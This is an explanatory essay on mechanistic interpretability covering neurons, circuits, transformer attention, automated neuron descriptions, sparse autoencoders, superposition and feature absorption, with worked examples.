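# How the Internal Parts of a Neural Network Combine to Produce Its Behaviour: Nodes, Circuits and Attention

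## What does it mean to explain a network by its internal parts?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers using many small arithmetic units. Engineers choose the arrangement of the units and a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings until the outputs fit the training data. Because engineers do not write the rules the network follows, they may build one that labels photographs or continues a sentence very well and still know little about how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to find out how by studying the network's internal parts.

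*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, gives a practical definition of success. People understand how a network makes decisions when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or do something useful, such as control it more precisely. Observing inputs and outputs is often not enough. The review mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding them. On a test set full of anglers' photographs, such a model could score as well as one that responds to fins. The two models work differently inside, but their outputs would show this only when someone tested them on a fish without a hand in the picture.

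### A network as a graph

A network is a graph: a set of nodes, with connections that carry numbers from one node to the next. The basic node is the neuron. It takes the values of the nodes in the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero:

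a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The x's are the earlier values, the w's are the weights, b is the bias, and a is the neuron's activation, its value on this input. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and no bias. Inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5. Inputs of 1 and 3 give a sum of −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations depend on the input.

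Without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new. The nonlinear step also makes the network hard to explain, because the effect of changing one input depends on whether the other inputs have already pushed the sum above zero.

Image networks usually apply the same neuron at every position in the picture, so one detector produces a grid of activations, called a channel. A node can be a neuron or any other value that an observer can read while the network runs, such as a weighted combination of several neurons.

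### Four questions about one neuron

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) closely studied neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines. One of these neurons responds to an arc at a particular angle with a radius of about 60 pixels.

To find out which inputs activate the neuron, the researchers looked through photographs from ImageNet, the collection on which the network had trained, and drew artificial curves of many shapes and angles. The neuron fired for curves near its own angle, and only weakly for straight lines and sharp corners. When they rotated a picture that activated it, its activation faded and the neuron for the neighbouring angle activated instead.

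Explaining how a neuron detects curves requires knowing which earlier nodes drive it. The weights show that its main inputs are simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. Simple curve detectors at a similar angle have positive weights at each point along the arc, and those at the opposite angle have negative ones. Olah and colleagues tested this explanation by setting all the weights by hand, and their handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. They did not understand the role of a long tail of small weights.

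The neuron also feeds later detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which *Zoom In* calls its clients. Its effect on them needs separate evidence, because a neuron could respond perfectly to curves even if no later node used its output. Sharkey and colleagues therefore prefer a description that covers both the causes of a node's activation and its effects.

The remaining question, which training examples shaped the neuron, is about how its weights were learned, not about any single run. To answer it, we would need to know how the neuron would differ if certain images had been missing from training. People easily confuse this with finding inputs that activate the neuron, because researchers often look for those inputs in the training set. But a neuron can respond strongly to a photograph taken years after its training ended, which can't have shaped it. *Zoom In* doesn't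 directly answer the question for curve detectors, but it reports that they also form in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, so no particular ImageNet picture can be necessary for curve detectors in general. Particular pictures might still have affected when one of them formed, or at what angle.

A larger literature also traces behaviour to training data, but it explains individual outputs. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort attribution methods by whether they credit a model's output to pieces of the input, training examples, or internal components. Data attribution, the second of these, scores each training example for its influence on one output. In its simplest form, a researcher removes one example, retrains the whole network, and records how much the output changes.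 This requires one training run per example, so most practical methods approximate it.

Such a method might find that forty photographs raised the network's probability of "Labrador retriever" for a new picture. That may be enough for someone looking for mislabelled data, but it does not show whether the photographs improved a detector for ears, fur or lawns. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) instead apply the calculation to a single unit by replacing the model's overall error with a measure of that unit's behaviour and considering only that unit's weights.

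### Pictures for hidden units

A readout of a hidden layer, one between a network's input and output, is a long list of unlabelled numbers. To make the list understandable, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) paired every neuron with a picture optimised to activate it strongly, and sorted the pairs by activation. They called the result a semantic dictionary in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article in the online journal Distill. Announcing the article on Google's research blog, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) contrasted the unhelpful "neuron 538 fired a little bit" with "the floppy ear detector fired".

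"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses pictures instead of words to describe what neurons detect, because a single English label can merge detectors that differ. GoogLeNet, for example, has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it.

Their other proposal was to attribute the network's output to detectors in a hidden layer instead of to pixels. The usual tool at the time was the saliency map, which colours each pixel of a photograph by its effect on the chosen class. The group thought pixels were a poor unit because a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours and shifts with brightness and contrast. They estimated each detector's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output rises as that activation rises. If a detector has an activation of 4 and the class score rises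 by 0.5 for each unit of activation, its estimated contribution is 2.

In the article's main example, the network classifies a photograph of a labrador. The floppy-ear detector fires, which raises the probability of both "Labrador retriever" and "beagle". A user of the interface can then trace back which detectors in the layer below contributed most to the ear detector. The resulting explanation runs from simple shapes to an ear to a breed, whereas a saliency map links pixels directly to the breed. The article also suggests, but does not implement, including training data in the explanation, so that users could see which examples most caused the ear detectors to fire.

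The labrador example shows what is possible in a favourable case, because the researchers picked GoogLeNet for its neurons, which seemed unusually meaningful. They acknowledged that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things such as cats and cars. They also conceded that attribution methods can mislead, because a nonlinear function does not divide neatly into separate contributions. They considered attribution sound between adjacent layers, where the mapping is close to linear. For layers further apart, they relied on their own experience that results looked consistent, which is weaker support. Because a layer can hold tens of thousands of neurons, they merged those that acted together on an image into a handful of groups. This step loses information and has to be repeated for every new image.

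### Three claims about features and circuits

*Zoom In* turned this way of looking at networks into a research programme based on three claims, which Olah and colleagues called "deliberately speculative". They compared the claims to the three about cells that Theodor Schwann published in 1839, the third of which proved badly wrong. The claims in *Zoom In* are likewise best read as hypotheses, strong enough that they could be proved wrong.

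The first claim is that features are the fundamental units of a network. A feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Often it is just one neuron, but it could also be 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another. The group based the claim on thousands of hours spent examining neurons, most of which had an understandable role. They knew that many colleagues disagreed, and that some thought image networks respond mainly to texture and local patterns. Polysemantic neurons also complicate the claim, and are the reason the group defined features as directions rather than simply as neurons. Five years later, Sharkey and colleagues still listed the nature of features among the field's central open questions, because "feature" had no satisfying formal definition.

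The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features themselves. For example, one circuit in InceptionV1 detects dog heads. Over three layers, it keeps separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Experiments can refute this kind of account, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. But an account of a dozen neurons doesn't explain the whole model, and in 2020 researchers could only hope that many such accounts would together explain it.

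The third claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, in four families of image network, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also pointed out a problem with earlier comparisons, which is that two highly correlated neurons may not represent the same feature. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, will fire on many of the same photographs. If universality holds, researchers can compile something like a periodic table of features. Research on circuits could continue if the claim is false, but researchers would have to start again with each important model.

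### From image models to transformers

The Distill articles dealt with image models. In December 2021, a group at Anthropic that again included Olah extended the programme to language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) began with toy transformers of at most two layers and removed the kind of layer they had found hardest to understand.

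The transformer is the network design behind models such as GPT-3. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it predicts the next one. An embedding table first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads the stream, computes something, and adds its result:

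final vector = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

Attention layers and MLP layers alternate. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information from the streams at earlier positions into the stream at the current one, using weights it computes from the content of both. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, the kind that Elhage and colleagues left out, processes each position separately through a hidden layer of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A further function turns the logits into probabilities.

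A transformer with no layers embeds a token and then unembeds it to predict the next one. Because it can use only the current token, the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In a transformer with layers, anything that depends on earlier tokens has to come through the attention heads.

Because the logits are a linear function of the running sum, they can be split into separate contributions from each head and each MLP layer. This ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues treated as a minor complication. They also use this linearity to relate distant layers. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a much later one gives what they call virtual weights, which measure how strongly the later layer draws on the earlier layer's output.

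Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, so their outputs must share directions, a condition known as superposition. The stream's individual coordinates also have no particular meaning, because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices that read from and write to it without changing the model's behaviour.

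Researchers have since tested the universality claim more systematically in language models. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five copies of the language model GPT-2 Small, each trained from a different random start. They called a neuron universal if the correlation between its activations and those of some neuron in another copy, measured over 5 million tokens, exceeded a randomised baseline by at least 0.5. Late in training, 5.7% of neurons passed. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 doubles that share and raising it to 0.6 cuts it to 2.4%, so the exact figure means little, but most neurons have no close counterpart at any of these thresholds. The universal neurons appear to matter a great deal, since setting them to zero disrupted the model's predictions, while setting all the others to zero reportedly changed little. If that is right, about 19 in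 20 neurons would be nearly dispensable, which is surprising enough to need independent replication.

Some attention heads change when a model is retrained from a different random start. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small models up to 50 times each, changing only the random start. They matched each head in one copy with the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy, judging similarity by where the heads attended on 100 prompts. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to have more influence on the model than their neighbours, which counts against the idea that important parts recur. Adding weight decay, a standard training option that restrains the size of the weights, made heads considerably more stable, so some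 of the variation comes from training choices rather than the task. The study compared only where heads attend, so two heads with the same attention pattern could still write different things.

Coarser comparisons give more support to universality. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream much more stable than the heads that write to it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that whole layers represent data in similar ways across random starts, architectures and even between vision and language, and that the similarity grows with size and performance. Researchers have disputed whether networks learn the same solution to modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and the answer depends on the level of description. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on identical data learned entirely different circuits for it. *On the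 geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined those architectures and found that their internal values formed the same class of geometric shapes. Two networks can therefore have solutions with the same shape even when no single neuron or head in one matches any in the other, so a circuit mapped in one model needs to be checked again in the next.

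## Which inputs make a node respond, and how is that turned into a description?

Examining a single neuron by hand, as Olah and colleagues did with the curve detector, is slow. The language model GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and researchers have since extracted millions of further features with sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rebuild a network's activations using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. At that scale, software has to find the inputs that activate each node, and usually has to write the description too.

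### The strongest examples in a dataset

The simplest method is to run a large collection of texts or images through the network, record the node's activation on each, and examine the ten or twenty inputs with the highest values. Whatever they have in common becomes the node's description.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how misleading such a list can be. They used BERT, a Google language model, to turn each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. Among questions from the website Quora, those with the highest values of neuron 221 asked what a song meant. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences opened with a date, such as the day in 1940 when a pilot rammed a German bomber. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who had seen only one of these lists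 would have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and in only 14% of the lists of random sentences. But the patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. Lists for randomly chosen directions contained patterns as often as lists for neurons.

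Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's space, where similar sentences lie near each other and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and resemble each other, whether or not the direction means anything. A coherent list of sentences is weak evidence on its own, so they advise testing every description on several datasets. Their "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's output vector. There is less reason to expect these to be meaningful than the hidden neurons of an MLP layer, so the problem may be milder elsewhere.

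A top-ten list also leaves out weak activations. Suppose a feature reaches 10 on the word "coffee", which occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and 2 on various unrelated words that together occur once in 1,000. The list will contain only "coffee", although about 99% of the feature's activations are on other words. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a test of five features whose descriptions all concerned coffee. The researchers chose ten words to fit each description, and every feature responded to all five groups of words, with no clearly stronger response to its own. One remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes as typical practice.

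### Building an input from scratch

A search can return only what the dataset contains, and it can't separate things that always occur together in it. Feature visualization instead starts from random noise and changes the input until the node fires strongly. For an image x, the goal is

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)]

where a(x) is the node's activation, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The method is gradient ascent. At each step, the software computes how fast the bracketed quantity rises as each pixel changes, then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it.

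The penalty, or regularisation, is necessary because nearly all possible images look like static. Training shaped the neuron's response to photographs but barely constrained its response to anything else, so unrestricted ascent usually ends in fine, high-contrast noise that activates the neuron without helping a viewer understand what it detects. A common penalty discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels. Another method shifts or rotates the image slightly at every step, which favours patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes. With either method, the final picture partly reflects the researcher's choice of regularisation rather than the neuron. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* nevertheless preferred optimised pictures to dataset examples, because examples can contain things that merely accompany whatever the neuron detects.

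Such pictures can lead to testable predictions. Researchers at OpenAI and Google extended the method from single neurons to combinations of neurons that fire together, and called the resulting maps activation atlases. One map suggested that an image classifier used noodles to tell woks from frying pans. The researchers then fooled the classifier 45% of the time by adding noodles to the corner of an image.

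Gradient ascent is hard to apply to text because there is no small step from one token to the next. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to do the search. They gave the copy a direction in the residual stream and rewarded it for writing text whose activations in the original model pointed the same way. Anyone can check the result by running the original model on the text. For sparse autoencoder features, a batch of eight texts activated the target 89% of the time, and for 30% of features it produced a stronger activation than any in the corpus. But the descriptions another model wrote from these texts were worse than those written from ordinary corpus passages. The generated texts were less varied, and a set of extreme examples may be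 narrow in the same way as a top-ten list.

### Overlap with labelled regions

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the search for a pattern with a measurement. It relies on a collection of images in which people have labelled the region that each concept occupies. For every unit, the researchers mark the pixels where its activation is unusually high and compare them with the labelled region for each concept. The score is intersection over union (IoU):

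IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one

If a unit is active on 40 pixels, the label "dog" covers 50, and 30 are in both, then 60 are in at least one, and the score is 30/60, or 0.5. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's description. The method can't find a concept that nobody labelled.

Dividing by the union penalises descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pets" neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron.

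| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

People often check a description by showing raters the images that most activate a neuron and asking whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so an overly broad description such as "animal" would get full marks. To catch this, raters also need to see inputs that activate the neuron weakly or not at all. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) budgets for three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, at about $2.20 per description.

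### Tracing an activation to tokens or pixels

Knowing that a neuron fires on a passage doesn't tell us which part of the passage caused it to fire. In a transformer, the cause may be an earlier token, because attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 6 on "stop" in "please don't stop". If replacing "don't" with "do" lowers the activation to 1, and replacing "please" with "kindly" leaves it at 6, the activation depends on "don't".

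Testing replacements requires a separate run for each token. A gradient gives an estimate for all tokens at once, using the same rule that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied to hidden detectors, with the node's activation in place of the class score:

contribution of token i ≈ eᵢ · ∂a/∂eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the token's embedding, and ∂a/∂eᵢ is the gradient, with one entry for each number in the embedding. If the embedding of "don't" were (1, 2) and the gradient were (0.5, 2), the contribution would be 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 4.5. Applying the same rule to pixels gives a saliency map for the neuron.

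Both methods can miss a cause. If either of two words is enough to activate the neuron, replacing one of them doesn't change its activation. A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and it is zero wherever a ReLU has switched the neuron off. Integrated gradients reduces this weakness by averaging gradients over a path of inputs.

### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the writing and the checking of descriptions. They applied their procedure to every neuron in GPT-2 XL:

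1. GPT-4 receives passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation of each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. A second copy of GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Take a neuron that responds mainly to animals, and two explanations of it:

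| | My | dog | chased | a | cat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 5 | |
| Simulated from "animals" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.92 |
| Simulated from "nouns and verbs" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.79 |

The score in the "animals" row is the correlation between the real and simulated activations. Subtracting each row's average from its values turns the real activations into −3, 5, −1, −3 and 2, and the simulated ones into −4, 6, −4, −4 and 6. The products of the pairs add up to 70, and the squares in the two rows add up to 48 and 120, so the correlation is 70/√(48 × 120), or 0.92. "Nouns and verbs" is a very poor description of this neuron, but it still scores 0.79 because five tokens are too few to test a description well.

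OpenAI's summary of the project reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those people wrote. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for neurons in one middle layer. The notes also describe a stricter test, in which the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions changed. This test took too much computation to use widely.

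Even high-scoring explanations did poorly in an audit. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they wrote new sentences containing words that fit the explanation and searched a corpus for other text that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired for a mention of Wednesday but not for a mention of Thursday.

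An explanation could score high despite such errors because each score came from just ten passages, five top-activating and five random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but "2001" will seldom appear in five random passages, so the error will usually have little effect on the score.

### Better scores and their limits

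Later work made descriptions much cheaper. The research group EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied automated description across several models and kinds of sparse autoencoder. Newer scoring methods require simpler answers from a judge model than a number for each token. In detection, the judge decides which passages activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted tokens are the right ones.

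Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by corrupting the labels that say where a concept is present. They removed half the correct labels at random, or added false ones, and checked whether the score fell as it should. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, and two measures that combine precision and recall. Correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top and random examples, as Bills and colleagues had done.

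A score that passes these checks can still be too noisy to use for a single feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features from two language models while changing one part of the pipeline at a time: the corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the explanation, or the explanation's wording. Together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. For simulation scores in the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. Average scores looked stable, but the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict, so a feature chosen for its high score may have scored well by luck. Detection was the steadiest method, while fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only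 the wording changed.

### Descriptions from agents that run experiments

In all these methods, the explainer writes its description from a fixed set of examples. An agent can instead create a new input, check whether the node fires, and revise the description. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an early agent of this kind for image models, which generates and edits pictures to test its own hypotheses.

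Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a similar loop for language models, with GPT-5 as the agent. The agent starts with four candidate explanations of a feature, writes test sentences for each, and accepts, rejects or refines them based on the feature's activations. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, described one feature as responding to English contractions in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't".

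Han and colleagues compared the two sources of descriptions on randomly chosen features from three models. In a late layer of GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy in using a description to write new text that activated the feature rose from 0.12 to 0.67 when the description came from the agent. Accuracy in predicting activations on held-out text rose less, from 0.52 to 0.68, and in one layer of another model it did not rise at all. The first measure favours the agent, because the agent works by repeatedly writing sentences to activate the feature. The comparison also used only ten features per layer.

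Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report that a refined description outranked the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that did the refining. This is weaker evidence for refinement than it looks, because each original was ranked against up to four refined descriptions. With four, a refined one would come first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. The ranking also used the same measures that had guided the refinement. The system's ability to report several competing descriptions may be more useful. For one feature, it could not establish whether the better description was code with equations or scientific prose, so it flagged the feature as polysemantic.

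### What a node responds to and what it causes

In its summary of the 2023 project, OpenAI acknowledged that the explanations covered only the inputs that make a neuron fire. A neuron that fires on full stops might make a capital letter more likely next, or it might help the model count sentences, and the description would be the same in both cases.

Huang and colleagues directly tested whether neurons affect the model's answers. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activation of a neuron that supposedly represented years with its value on another prompt. If the neuron did represent the year, the answer should have changed to match the year in the other prompt. Across their tasks, they found little or no evidence that individual neurons had such an effect.

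Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, described features by their effects on the model's output. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest logits. The other holds the feature at a high value while the model runs and records which tokens' logits change most. One feature fired on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promoted the concept of war. Both facts are needed to infer its likely role in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

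To compare descriptions, the group amplified a feature, let the model write, and asked a judge model to use the description to pick the resulting text out of three sets. For one group of features in Google's Gemma-2, the judge picked the right set 49% of the time with descriptions from top-activating examples and 57% of the time with those from the unembedding matrix. Guessing would give 33%, so neither kind is dependable. Descriptions from top-activating examples were better at identifying which inputs activate a feature. Descriptions that combined all three sources beat those from any single source on both tests, except that a more elaborate input-based method remained best at describing inputs.

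Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had an agent do both jobs and explain how a feature's triggers relate to its effects. The agent tests its description of the triggers on sentences that should activate the feature and on near misses that should not, then amplifies the feature in contexts where it is naturally active. Triggers and effects had different meanings in 70.7% of the Gemma-2 features for which both descriptions were reliable. Language models made many of these judgements, but a second model made the same pass-or-fail decision in 80% to 87% of cases, and two human researchers agreed with over 90% of the decisions in a sample of 40 features. If the 70.7% figure is roughly right, a description of inputs alone gives the wrong idea of what most such features do.

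The agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature, while the simpler method of amplifying the feature and recording the changed logits used fewer than 5,000. Describing a million features with the agent would take roughly 760 billion tokens, so for now agents are more practical for a small selection of features than for a whole dictionary.

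## What should count as a node?

A short phrase can't accurately describe a neuron that does three unrelated jobs, which may be part of the reason the descriptions of most neurons in GPT-2 XL scored so poorly in OpenAI's 2023 project. Researchers have therefore looked for better units to describe, first among directions that a second model finds in the activations, and more recently among pieces of the weights. In autumn 2026, some of them argued that neurons had been good units all along.

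### Neurons and the cat-and-car problem

The best argument for treating neurons as nodes is that the network computes with them. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so one neuron can switch off while its neighbour stays on. The layer's coordinates therefore matter in a way that those of the residual stream do not. Neurons can also be identified without a second model, which could introduce errors of its own.

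The standard example used to argue against treating neurons as nodes is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) cites this unit and concludes that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" because so many neurons are polysemantic. Polysemanticity also makes circuits hard to read. If this neuron has a positive weight to a later one, we can't tell from the weight alone whether cats or cars activate the later neuron.

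### Superposition

Most researchers came to explain polysemanticity by superposition. A layer with 1,000 neurons can have only 1,000 perpendicular directions, but the network might benefit from representing many more properties. It can represent them with overlapping directions, as long as few of the properties are present at once.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

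f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The network reads a feature's strength by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference. A ReLU turns them into zeros, leaving 1, 0 and 0, which are the actual strengths of the three features.

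The arrangement works less well when features occur together. If the first two are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after the ReLU both appear at half their true strength. If all three are present at strength 1, their directions cancel and every reading is 0. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a tighter arrangement with five concepts on two neurons, in which "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". Each neuron, examined alone, responds to several concepts, although every concept has its own direction.

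Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces such arrangements. Their model squeezes n features into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

loss = average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here x lists the true strengths of the features, h is the compressed version of x, and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The researchers varied this probability, the importance of the features, and the numbers of features and dimensions.

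When features were usually present, the model gave the m most important ones a dimension each and ignored the others. As features became rarer, it represented more of them than it had dimensions. Without the ReLU it never did this, however rare the features were. In a version with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Another toy model computed the absolute values of more inputs than it had neurons, so superposition can occur during computation as well as in storage.

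These experiments show that superposition can help a network, but the researchers chose the features. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so it is much harder to establish how far superposition explains its polysemantic neurons.

### Features from a second model

If a network does use superposition, finding its features means recovering a large set of overlapping directions from the activations alone. In the usual sparse autoencoder, an encoder turns the activations x into feature strengths f, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation x̂:

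f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Each column of W_d gives the direction of one feature, and training keeps each column at length 1. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second adds λ for every unit of feature strength. In the triangle example, an encoder whose rows are the three directions would turn (1, 0) into the strengths 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder would rebuild (1, 0) exactly from those strengths.

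The penalty on feature strengths also makes the autoencoder underestimate them. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the autoencoder's estimate and λ is the weight of the penalty. This loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so if λ is 0.2, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

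*Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and examined a dictionary of 4,096 features. The features included ones for DNA sequences, Arabic script and base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. A rater scored the interpretability of neurons and features on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 12 for features but 0 for neurons, because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the median neuron. Anthropic's summary, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, added that activating a feature artificially changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

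These results made learned features the usual choice over neurons, and by 2024 Anthropic had trained a dictionary of 34 million features on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. In July 2024, Olah described remaining obstacles in "The Next Five Hurdles", part of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. One of his concerns was features that no dictionary had found. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that a large fraction of a network may be effectively unobservable "dark matter".

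### Problems with learned features

A larger dictionary often divides a feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Anthropic compared dictionary size to a knob that sets the resolution, from coarse to detailed. Using dictionary size this way is reasonable, but it undermines the claim that features are the network's own units, because the researcher decides how many there will be.

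Feature absorption is harder to defend. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found a feature that seemed to fire on words starting with S but did not fire on "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed the information about the word's first letter.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both properties are present at strength 1. The penalty for using two separate features is λ(1 + 1), or 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same activations with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, the combined feature never causes an error. The "starts with S" feature now means "starts with S, except in certain words", and a list of its strongest examples would not show the exceptions.

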